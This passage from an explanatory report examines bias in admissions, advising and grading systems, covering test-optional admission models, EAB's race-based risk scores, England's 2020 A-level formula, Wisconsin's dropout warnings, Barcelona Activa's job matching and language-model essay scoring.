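A policy change can also remove an input. In *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, Van Busum and Fang (2024) studied applications to the science school of a large American urban university, which made test scores optional in 2021. Before then, applicants needed an SAT score of at least 1080 and a grade average of at least 3.0 for direct admission. After the change, applicants who withheld their scores needed an average of 3.3 and evidence that they were ready for university mathematics.

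Van Busum and Fang applied both sets of thresholds to people who had applied under the old policy. Women made up 61% of those who met the old thresholds and 68% of those who met the new grade threshold. The share of non-white applicants rose from 33% to 39%, and the share of first-generation applicants rose from 18% to 24%.

They also trained models to predict the school's decisions on about 11,600 applicants from the years when scores were required and 7,900 from the years when they were optional. A third model used both sets of applicants with all scores removed. Sex, race and first-generation status were inputs in every model. These are average error rates over 500 random splits of the data, where a false negative is an applicant whom the school admitted directly and the model would have rejected:

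| | Scores required | Scores optional | All years, scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False negative rate** | | | |
| Men / women | 8.8% / 10.4% | 6.1% / 4.1% | 11.2% / 11.7% |
| White / non-white | 7.9% / 13.5% | 3.6% / 6.5% | 8.5% / 16.5% |
| Other / first-generation | 8.4% / 14.8% | 4.6% / 5.8% | 9.5% / 19.4% |
| **False positive rate** | | | |
| Men / women | 18.4% / 14.0% | 24.4% / 28.1% | 28.9% / 34.5% |
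| White / non-white | 19.7% / 11.3% | 29.5% / 24.4% | 37.4% / 28.4% |
| Other / first-generation | 17.7% / 10.7% | 27.3% / 24.5% | 34.2% / 29.0% |

Giving a model the group variables didn't equalise its errors. The third model shows that a missing input can raise errors more for one group than for another. For most of its applicants, the school had based its decision partly on a score that the model didn't have. Compared with the model for the years when scores were required, its false negative rate was 4.6 percentage points higher for first-generation applicants and 1.1 points higher for the others.

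Base rates probably account for part of this. First-generation students were 24% of applicants but only 18% of those who met the old thresholds. A model that lacks the deciding fact relies on what usually happened to similar people, which hurts qualified members of a group the school rarely admitted. The missing score affected women differently. The model had to rely on grades and wrongly admitted more women than men, which fits the finding that more women met the grade threshold than the combined one.

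In this study, as with GRADE, an "error" is a disagreement with the school. The data don't include students' results after admission, so they can't show whether test scores or grades better measured the students who gained from the new policy.

### Race as an input in advising software

In March 2021 the reporter Todd Feathers revealed that some universities were using race in models that score students they have already admitted. The models were part of Navigate, advising software from the education company EAB. Navigate estimates how likely a student is to drop out if they stay in the same major. More than 500 American universities used its algorithms, which EAB trained on two to ten or more years of each university's own student records.

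The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) reports that documents from four large public universities listed race as a predictor, in some cases a "high impact" one, in software that rates students' risk. The software rated Black students high risk at up to four times the rate of white students. Its Major Explorer feature showed advisers how a student's risk would fall if they changed subject. Faculty members said the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students towards "easier" majors and away from mathematics and science.

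Ed Venit, an EAB executive, replied that universities choose the variables, and that the option to include race was meant to highlight disparities and "prod schools to take action". That defence depends on universities knowing what they had chosen, but several said they did not know exactly how the software weighed race, and administrators at Texas A&M did not know that the model used it at all.

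Texas A&M stopped showing the scores to advisers and asked EAB for models without race, while the University of Houston changed nothing. EAB said its partner universities disagreed about using demographic data and that it was reviewing the issue with them. By 2024, EAB had renamed the scores. The University of Central Florida's *Florida Sunshine Law Request* (2024), a public record, calls each one a "Predicted Support Level", an estimate of how much help a student needs to graduate on time in their current major.

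The Markup's figures show unequal ratings but not how much of the difference came from the race input. Grades and family income may have produced most of it, in which case Texas A&M's new models would give ratings similar to the old ones. Whether a high score hurts a student also depends on how advisers respond, since they may offer tutoring or suggest leaving engineering.

### Should a model see group membership?

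The case for letting a model see the group is strongest when an input measures groups unequally. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes simulations of this, first published with colleagues in 2023. They generate artificial people, so the researchers know everyone's true skill. In the college admissions example, the recorded test score is:

score = skill − β × (1 for group B, 0 for group A) + random noise

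If β is 10, an applicant from B with a score of 60 is on average as skilled as one from A with 70. A model given applicants' group membership can learn to add the 10 points back, but one without that information has to treat equal scores alike, so it underrates applicants from B.

Baumann and colleagues compared this with a case in which the scores are correct but earlier disadvantage has left B with lower skills, and, in a lending example, with one in which the labels are wrong:

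| What causes the difference | Effect of hiding the group from the model |
|---|---|
| Scores are correct, but B has had fewer chances to build skills | None, because the scores already carry the difference |
| Skills are equal, but scores understate B's | Accuracy falls and a disparity appears |
| Skills and inputs are equal, but labels understate B's success | The disparity disappears |

The last row shows the main difficulty with giving models group membership as an input. If the labels are biased against B, a model with that input will learn the bias. A real university has only scores and labels, and the first two cases can look very similar in its data, so it needs outside evidence to tell which one it faces.

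Real student data can behave like the second case. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) compared models that predict college grades, holding the share of admitted students with a grade average below 2.75 at 14% under each model. Black students made up 7% of those admitted by a model that ignored race and 19% of those admitted by a model that used it. A third method, which adjusted the high school inputs so that Black and white applicants had the same averages, reached 11%. The model that ignored race placed some applicants among the riskiest fifth when the model that used race correctly placed them in the safest tenth.

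Opponents object that such a model judges people by the record of their group. It may also be illegal in the United States. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argued that universities might defend corrections for race as a way to achieve diversity, but warned that the courts expected them to consider each applicant individually. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, which removed most of the basis for that defence. A later section covers the legal limits on correcting scores by group.

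Universities can also use proxies for race with the aim of including applicants rather than excluding them. *Using Correlates of Race in Admissions* examines whether they could broaden access by using indicators correlated with race instead of race itself.

When the cause of unequal measurement is known, recording it can work better than either approach. In the example of advanced courses, 40% of the applicants from B who took fewer than three are well prepared, so a model given only their group would estimate a 40% chance for each of them. A model given what each school offered would estimate 20% for those who could have taken the courses and 50% for those who could not.

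## Cut-offs, adjustment formulas and human review

An institution can treat one group worse than another even when its scores measure both equally well. Its staff choose the cut-off, exempt some people from the usual rule, decide what reviewers see, and often put people through several rounds of selection. These choices don't change the model, so a test of the model alone can miss their effects.

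### One set of scores, three cut-offs

Suppose the university scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and considers three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 75 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

The scores are the same in every row. The groups differ most, in relative terms, at the top of the scale, so the ratio falls as the university becomes more selective. Cutting the number of places could therefore turn a pass under the four-fifths rule into a fail.

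The strictest cut-off looks worst if we compare acceptance rates but best if we compare rejection rates. At a cut-off of 0.3, the university rejects 25 people from B and 15 from A, so B's rejection rate is 1.7 times A's. At 0.7, it rejects 90 from B and 80 from A, so B's rate is only 1.1 times A's.

### What reviewers see

Software often shows staff a label or a list instead of a score. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 are practically the same, but if only one is marked "recommended", a busy reader may treat them very differently.

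A list also directs attention away from everyone who isn't on it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes an adviser at a public college who spends a month arranging meetings, tutoring and financial advice for forty students whom a vendor's software has flagged as likely to drop out. At the college on which the example is based, the software gave international students the highest predicted chances of success because earlier international students had completed their courses at high rates. An international student in trouble might therefore never appear on the list, and the adviser could neglect that student even while treating the forty listed students impartially.

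### Small losses at every stage

Many institutions select people in stages, and small differences in groups' pass rates can multiply from one stage to the next. Suppose an employer has four stages and group B passes each one at 93% of group A's rate. If A's pass rate is 80% at every stage, B's is 74.4%.

| Candidates left | Group A | Group B | B's number ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
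| After stage 1 | 800 | 744 | 0.93 |
| After stage 2 | 640 | 554 | 0.86 |
| After stage 3 | 512 | 412 | 0.80 |
| After stage 4 | 410 | 306 | 0.75 |

Each stage alone easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, because 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. An employer that bought a different product for each stage could find that all four passed their audits even though the overall result was unequal. If many employers use the same vendor's model, a candidate rejected by one may also be rejected by the others.

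Losses don't always build up like this, because a later stage can favour the group that an earlier one held back. The institution therefore has to measure each stage and the process as a whole.

### England's 2020 A-level grades

In England, most students who apply to university take A-levels at 18, usually in three subjects. The government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then had teachers estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject and rank the students within each subject. Exam boards turned these estimates and rankings into final grades with a formula that Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out in full.

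This was a statistical formula, not a model trained by machine learning. The closest it came to learning was a table of percentages that officials had counted from earlier results. For each school, subject and grade, it calculated the share of students who should get that grade or a better one:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's students who reached that grade over the previous three years. The terms p and q are the shares predicted from national patterns and students' GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, for the earlier students (p) and this year's (q). They adjust for the strength of the class. The term r shrinks this adjustment if GCSE records are missing for part of either group. The boards then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In large classes, they did not use the grades that teachers had suggested.

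In an invented example, a school has 60 past students in a subject and 20 this year, and the two groups have similar GCSE results. Teachers rank one student, Maya, first and expect her to get an A*, the top grade.

| Grade | Past students | This year, teachers' grades | This year, formula's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 15 | 4 | 5 |
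| E | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| U (fail) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Maya gets an A because nobody at her school got an A* in the past three years. Her teachers already ranked her first, so they can't do anything more for her. The student they ranked last drops from a D to a fail because one in twenty past students failed. In all, the formula lowers 14 of the 20 grades.

The GCSE adjustment helps Maya less than one might expect. In an example table that Ofqual published, 36.1% of students in the top tenth for GCSE results went on to get an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth tenth. If Maya is in the top tenth and replaces someone from the fifth, the predicted share of A*s in her class rises by (36.1 − 0.5)/20, or 1.8 percentage points. That is about a third of one student, which rounds down to none. The predicted number of students with at least an A rises from 1 to 1.7, which rounds up to 2. Maya's excellent GCSEs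 would therefore earn an A for the student ranked second and leave her own grade where it was. (A final step moved the grade boundaries slightly to bring national totals into line, which could shift students close to a boundary.)

At a school where 10% of past students had got an A*, the same formula would have allocated two A*s, and Maya would have received one.

### The exemption for small classes

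Ofqual did not apply the formula fully to small classes, because a handful of past results says little about the next few students. It measured size with the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the number in the past data, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If the result was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Above 15, the formula alone decided. In between, the boards blended the two:

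| Students this year | Past students | Harmonic mean | Weight of teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0% |

The exemption is statistically reasonable, but teachers had been generous. Their grades would have put 37.7% of entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019, so students in small classes kept the benefit of that generosity, while the formula removed it for everyone else. Of the schools and colleges that taught Latin, 72% had few enough students to keep the teachers' grades, compared with 9% of those that taught mathematics. The share of students with at least an A exceeded Ofqual's prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and by 0.4 in mathematics.

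Ofqual had foreseen this. It could have kept the national totals steady by marking large classes down to offset the small ones, but refused because students in large classes would have received worse grades than they deserved. That was a fair reason, but students from both compete for the same university places, so the bonus for small classes still put those in large classes at a disadvantage.

### Who lost, and Ofqual's defence

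The formula lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had suggested and raised about 2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Results still rose overall compared with 2019, by different amounts in different kinds of school:

| Share of grades at A or above | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
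| Comprehensive schools | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained the most percentage points, but they also started from the highest level. Relative to where they started, their share of top grades rose by 11%, compared with 10% for comprehensives. Colleges stand out more, because their share rose by only 1 to 2%. Class size is the most likely explanation, since private schools tend to teach small groups and colleges large ones.

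Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) defends the formula mainly as a protection for students. Teachers had no common standard, and some schools were more generous than others. Without an adjustment, a student at a strict school would have lost out to an equally good student at a lenient one. The summary also says that Ofqual's analyses show "no evidence" that the process introduced bias.

Before the results came out, Ofqual tested the formula on 2019 data and found that its errors had little to do with a school's social or ethnic makeup. Afterwards, it compared the gaps between groups in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019, allowing for students' earlier attainment. The only change that passed its threshold for practical importance was that boys lost a lead of about a tenth of a grade over comparable girls. Some smaller changes went against disadvantaged groups. Students with special educational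 needs but no formal statement of them lost 0.09 of a grade relative to students without such needs, and Black students lost 0.05 relative to white students. But students from the poorest third of neighbourhoods gained 0.03 relative to the middle third. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) also reports that the formula cut teachers' grades more for better-off students at A and A*, and more for poorer students at lower grades.

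This is decent evidence that the formula didn't shift many grades from one large social group to another. But Ofqual had designed the formula to reproduce past results, so the 2020 results were likely to resemble those from 2018 and 2019. If exams in those years had put a group at an unfair disadvantage, the comparison wouldn't show the same disadvantage in 2020. Group averages also can't show what happened to Maya, because a strong student's loss at one school can cancel out a weak student's gain at another. Ofqual's accuracy test can miss individual errors too. In 51 of the 55 A-levels it tested on 2019 data, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, but Maya's A would count as accurate by that standard.

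A student's school is not a protected characteristic, but many people thought it unfair to cap students' grades by school. The results came out on 13 August 2020, and Ofqual abandoned the formula within days, after students protested. Students then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). That would have given Maya her A*. It also brought back the problem Ofqual had set out to solve, because students with strict teachers now competed against students with generous ones.

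### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023 the US state of Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated how likely pupils in the last years before high school were to graduate from high school on time. Unlike Ofqual's formula, it used machine learning. Its models had more than 40 inputs, including race, family income and test results. Each pupil's school saw the estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

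*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes how the state's education department labelled pupils by risk. The department set a threshold of 0.785, with a margin of error of about 0.03 on each side. A score below about 0.755 meant high risk and one above about 0.815 meant low risk. The department had chosen the threshold to put a suitable number of pupils in each category, so "high risk" didn't mean that a pupil would probably drop out. About 11% of pupils got that label, and nearly 70% of them graduated on time.

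Journalists at The Markup (2023) found that false alarms, where pupils labelled high risk went on to graduate, were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.60. A lower score means higher predicted risk, so a school that started with the lowest scores would help White pupils before non-White pupils who needed help just as much.

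Both can be true. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 pupils, and each pupil has either a 98% or an 80% chance of graduating. The system labels every pupil with an 80% chance high risk, and gives them the scores that Perdomo and colleagues found.

| | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with a 98% chance (low risk label) | 900 | 600 |
| Pupils with an 80% chance (high risk label) | 100 | 400 |
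| Score of those labelled high risk | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Pupils who graduate | 962 | 908 |
| of these, labelled high risk | 80 (8%) | 320 (35%) |

Among pupils who graduate, non-White pupils are four times as likely as White pupils to have carried the label. But if a tutoring scheme has only 100 places and gives them to the pupils with the lowest scores first, White pupils get all of them. Non-White pupils are then more exposed to any stigma from the label, and are the last to be offered the help meant to justify it.

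False alarms are also hard to interpret in a system like this. If a school helps a pupil because of a warning and the pupil then graduates, the warning counts as false even though it worked. To test separately whether the label helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just on either side of a threshold. A pupil who narrowly gets a high-risk label is almost identical to one who narrowly avoids it, so a difference in their graduation rates should come from the label.

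Among 1,888 such pupils, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label. A gain of five points would be substantial, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the real effect could be large or zero, and it remains unclear whether nearly a decade of warnings helped.

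One reason may be that nobody had settled how schools should respond to a warning. The department recommended that schools deal with high-risk pupils first but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no set guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated that facts about a pupil's school and district predict dropout nearly as well as facts about the pupil. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and giving money to those schools would help many of the same pupils without labelling any of them. The researchers warn that this may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

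### Barcelona Activa

Software and human judgement are harder to separate at Barcelona Activa, the city employment service whose 497,000 records were an earlier example of missing outcomes. Galdón-Clavell divides its process into seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The service assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and search words.
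4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. The platform returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist from them.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

Judged by its overall results for men and women, the process looks fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. The shortlists look different once the records are split by pay and hours:

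| Share of candidates shortlisted | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for the better jobs. Two of the ratios fall below the American threshold of 0.8. The service also matched women to vacancies that paid €1,147 less on average than those it matched to men. Women's matches also paid less within 15 of 20 sectors, so women's concentration in low-paid sectors can't fully explain the gap.

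The audit found no candidates aged 55 or over at any stage, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may not have registered, or employers and analysts may have filtered them out. But a few would probably have remained after hundreds of separate decisions, so a fixed rule or missing data seems a more likely explanation for their complete absence. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that someone may have cut these people from the dataset before the auditors received it.

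### Whether human review helped

Disparities appeared at Barcelona Activa even though a person made the final decision, a safeguard that institutions often cite in answer to concerns about bias. People were involved from start to finish. Employers wrote the requirements, analysts chose the search words and the shortlists, and employers did the hiring.

The audit's most direct evidence is a comparison between the candidates matched to vacancies and those whom analysts then shortlisted. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare, where they were already the majority, and did not change significantly in the other fifteen. Human selection therefore didn't generally correct the imbalance between men and women, and in a few male-dominated fields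 the imbalance was larger among the shortlisted candidates.

That doesn't prove that the analysts discriminated. The records contain nothing about qualifications, skills or experience, so the men on those shortlists may have been better suited to the jobs. The order in which the platform listed people may also have influenced the analysts. TalentClue's owner didn't disclose the platform's matching logic or any fairness tests to the agency or the auditors. The platform has filters for sex and age, but nobody recorded when analysts used them.

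Other gaps in the data weaken some findings. About 24% of records don't give the candidate's gender. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.9%, higher than their rate in any of the three pay bands, so the bands must leave out many records with higher rates. The reassuring hiring figures may be the least reliable, because the service doesn't systematically find out whom employers hire. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting became rarer for everyone. The five-year averages may therefore not describe the service today.

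The other cases also give little support to the idea that having a person in the process is enough protection. At DUO, the gap between students with and without a migration background grew most when staff picked names from the list. In England, teachers knew more about their students than any formula could capture, but once they had submitted their rankings, they could not raise a student above the school's past results.

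Reviewers can correct a tool's mistakes only in the files they see. In the first section's example, the imagined university's tool selected 602 applicants and rejected 25 people from group B who would have graduated. Admissions officers who read only the 602 selected files can remove people but can't find any of those 25. GRADE's reviewers in Texas did look at low-scoring files, but they gave most of them only a quick check, with the score in front of them. Virginia Tech's system, described in the next section, at least has a human and an AI score the same essays.

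Reviewers can also undo a correction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that when an institution builds a social goal into its predictions, decision-makers who disagree with the goal may ignore the predictions altogether.

Galdón-Clavell recommends that services like Barcelona Activa record analysts' search terms and other interventions, and that public agencies buy software only from vendors that give them enough access for an independent audit. If a service also recorded the profiles that each search left out, it could see whether women are excluded when the platform returns its results or when an analyst reads them.

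## Language models that read essays and case notes

GRADE and Rotterdam's welfare model learned from files that the institution could open. A university that uses a large language model to read application essays can't see most of the text the model learned from, because the company that built the model chose that text and rarely publishes it. The university therefore can't count how many of the writers came from group B or find out what other people wrote about that group.

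### How a language model arrives at a score

A developer trains a language model on trillions of words from websites, books and other sources, adjusting the model's weights until it is good at predicting the next word of a passage. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions. A university can send the trained model an essay with a marking scheme and ask for a score. The model returns a number that would plausibly come next in the text.

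The university can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on essays that people have already marked. This stage resembles the training in earlier sections, and it can copy the markers' prejudices in the same way. But it often changes the model very little. A common method, low-rank adaptation, keeps each of the model's tables of weights, W, and adds a correction:

adapted weights = W + s × (B × A)

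Training sets only the numbers in B and A, two narrow tables, while s is a fixed number that sets the size of the correction. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million weights. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they hold 640,000 numbers, or 2.6% as many. A university that checked its own marked essays for bias would examine only a small part of what shaped the scores.

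### Universities that use them

In 2025 Virginia Tech, a large public university in the US, added an AI reader to its admissions process after receiving a record 57,622 applications. Applicants answer four short questions. Previously, two people scored each answer on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and the AI reader each score the answer, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, the AI only confirms the human reader's score, and admissions staff make every final decision.

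The main benefit is speed. The AI reader can read about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person takes about two minutes per essay. The university expected to save at least 8,000 hours of reading and to send out decisions a month earlier, as Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*.

Juan Espinoza, the vice provost in charge of enrolment, told Forbes in an interview reposted by *College Admissions News* that the AI reader consists of three language models that vote on each score, and that staff first remove identifying details from the answers. He said this version had the least bias and disagreed least with human readers. But close agreement with human readers doesn't show that those readers were fair, as the program at St George's demonstrated. Removing a name also doesn't change how the applicant writes.

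The two-point rule is a sensible check on individual essays and stricter than the old rule, but it is much worse at catching a small error that affects a whole group. Suppose the AI reader scores essays from group B one point too low on average. Most of those scores will still be within two points of the human reader's, so no second person will look at them. If the university averages the two scores, group B loses half a point. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) describes a guideline from language testing under which automated and human scores should differ on average by no more than 0.15 standard deviations. If the essay scores had a standard deviation of two points, the limit would be 0.3 points.

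Virginia Tech could find such an error by comparing the average human and AI scores for each group, since it has both for every answer. Its researchers tested the system for accuracy and fairness before launch, and Espinoza promised that research papers would follow. Results from the first admissions cycle don't appear to be public. Espinoza and Pacheco (2026) presented the system in *Admissions in the Age of AI* at a conference that April, but the description of their session contains no figures.

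In January 2025, The Daily Tar Heel, the student newspaper at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, reported that the university was using AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of applicants' essays. Applicants, parents and students complained, and the university updated its admissions website. According to the new wording, quoted by Gecker, the AI provides "data points" about essays and school transcripts, and trained people evaluate every application. It is unclear how much these data points affect admissions decisions. If they still cover grammar and style, applicants who grew up speaking a language other than English could be harmed the most.

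Purdue University in Indiana used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score about 1,200 statements of purpose for its 2026 summer research programme. The model gave each statement up to 18 points and had to quote passages to support its marks, according to *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026). The programme's coordinator then went through the applicants in order of score and finished in about four hours. That is an average of 12 seconds per applicant, too little time to read a statement of 500 to 2,000 words. The coordinator probably spent longer on the top of the list and hardly any time on the rest.

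Aggarwal and colleagues also scored the statements with two other OpenAI models. For statements that GPT-5.2 gave 13 points or more, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores averaged about two points or less. For statements it gave fewer than 10 points, the gap averaged four points or more. The choice of model therefore mattered most for applicants with low scores, whose files the coordinator reached last. Purdue had not yet compared the scores systematically with human graders' scores or checked them for differences between groups.

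*The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) reports on a survey of American graduate admissions staff that ETS, which runs the TOEFL English test, carried out in February 2025. About 73% agreed that AI would make candidates easier to evaluate within two to four years, but 71% disagreed that it would make admissions fairer. Respondents rated the ethics of letting AI judge an applicant's overall quality without further human evaluation at an average of 1.54, on a scale from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). While 90% had at least some idea of what bias in AI means, only 23% felt confident enough to act on that knowledge. Only 125 to 140 of the surveyed association's 1,207 members answered these questions, and they chose to take part, so the profession as a whole may think differently. The survey also predates Virginia Tech's system.

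### TOEFL essays in eleven first languages

A model can score writers differently by first language even when nobody tells it what that language is. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. Gayed used a version fine-tuned on 480 human-scored TOEFL essays about two topics. The model then scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays from 2006–07 on eight new topics, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. It used a 0-to-5 scale with half-point steps.

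At least two trained raters scored each of the 12,100 essays, but the public data include only the band each score fell in: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model put 77.8% of essays in the same band as the raters and was off by two bands on only two essays. A buyer who saw only those figures would have little reason to worry.

Gayed compared essays that human raters had placed in the same band, because the groups differ in how well they write English and the average score for each language would not reveal bias. The raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers'. Speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high.

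These gaps are smaller than one step on the scale, but they can decide which band an essay lands in. Combining Gayed's figures for the seven languages gives these shares:

| | European first language | East Asian first language |
|---|---|---|
| Low-band essays that the model put in a higher band | 52% | 34% |
| High-band essays that the model put in a lower band | 21% | 44% |

Strong writers from the East Asian group were about twice as likely as strong writers from the European group to be marked down a band. The model scored weak East Asian writers more accurately, because it tended to mark the East Asian group down and the weak writers' essays belonged in the low band.

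Gayed then asked whether the fine-tuning essays could explain the pattern. The offsets below show how far each group's scores were from the average for essays in the same band, measured in standard deviations:

| First language | Essays in the fine-tuning data | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83 | −0.23 |
| Korean | 56 | −0.34 |
| Spanish | 52 | +0.11 |
| Japanese | 50 | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 30 | −0.24 |
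| German | 26 | +0.55 |
| French | 23 | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 13 | +0.29 |
| Turkish | 9 | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 7 | −0.10 |
| Italian | 5 | −0.01 |

A shortage of fine-tuning essays can't explain why the East Asian groups scored low. Chinese had the most essays but a negative offset, while Spanish and Korean had almost the same number of essays but offsets in opposite directions. Across all 11 languages, groups with more essays tended to have lower offsets, though the link was not statistically significant. Hindi speakers also did better than Spanish and Italian speakers, so the results don't divide simply between Europe and Asia.

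This result covers only the 480 essays. Google had already trained Gemma on an enormous amount of text, and outsiders can't count how much of it Korean or German speakers wrote in English. Too little text from some groups in that earlier training could still have contributed to the offsets.

Gayed leaves open two explanations for the gap, and both may be true. The first is that the human bands are too coarse. The high band runs from 4 to 5, and if European-language writers in it mostly deserved a 5 and East Asian-language writers a 4, the model would be right to score them differently. This probably accounts for some of the gap, because raters put 43% of the European-language essays in the high band and 22% of the East Asian-language ones, and a group with more essays above a boundary is likely to have more just below it too. The second is that the model is biased, responding to habits of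 organisation, sentence structure or characteristic mistakes in a way that departs from the TOEFL marking scheme.

An earlier study that Gayed cites found that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers, more than it did speakers of Chinese, French or Spanish. The offset is probably not unique to Gemma. But both models scored essays from the same collection, so the agreement fits either explanation. The raters' original scores or a second marking of a sample of essays would help settle the question.

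Older scoring software has similar problems. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared three language models with a traditional scoring program on 541 essays by American children in grades 3 and 4. Both kinds of software gave scores that differed from human scores for children still learning English, and the traditional program had larger gaps overall. A school that replaced the traditional program with a language model might reduce the bias without getting rid of it.

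### Changing the style and keeping the content

An experimenter can separate style from quality by rewriting the same answer in different ways. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers to questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three more versions of each, one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded every version from 1 to 10. The researchers instructed both models to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English.

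The models penalised the essays anyway:

| Average points lost by essays | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, the losses were mostly close to zero. A model can recognise a correct equation however the student introduces it, but an essay has no single right answer, so its wording affects the grade more.

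The experiment used only 20 essay questions, and the researchers wrote the answers themselves. Slang can also make an argument vaguer, so some of the lost points may reflect content rather than style. Still, the penalties for non-native phrasing are large enough that a university should test whether an instruction to ignore style works before relying on it.

Newer models also give style too much weight. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models matched the human examiners' degree class between 35% and 65% of the time. They gave higher marks for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, which often have little to do with academic quality. Their marks were also closer to the middle of the scale, several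 points lower than the examiners' for an essay given 75 out of 100 and several points higher for one given 50.

The Cambridge researchers didn't report results by first language or family background, but marking that rewards varied vocabulary and complex sentences would tend to hurt applicants who write in a second language or whose schools gave them little practice in formal prose. The three models' marks were also much closer to one another's than to the examiners'. This matters for a system like Virginia Tech's, where several models vote, because voting can cancel out one model's random mistake but not a bias towards long sentences that all the models share.

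### Applicants from poorer families

Some parts of an application state a person's circumstances directly. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 imaginary applicants whose grades, test scores and family incomes followed patterns in real American data. They asked four small open models to admit or reject these applicants on behalf of 60 colleges.

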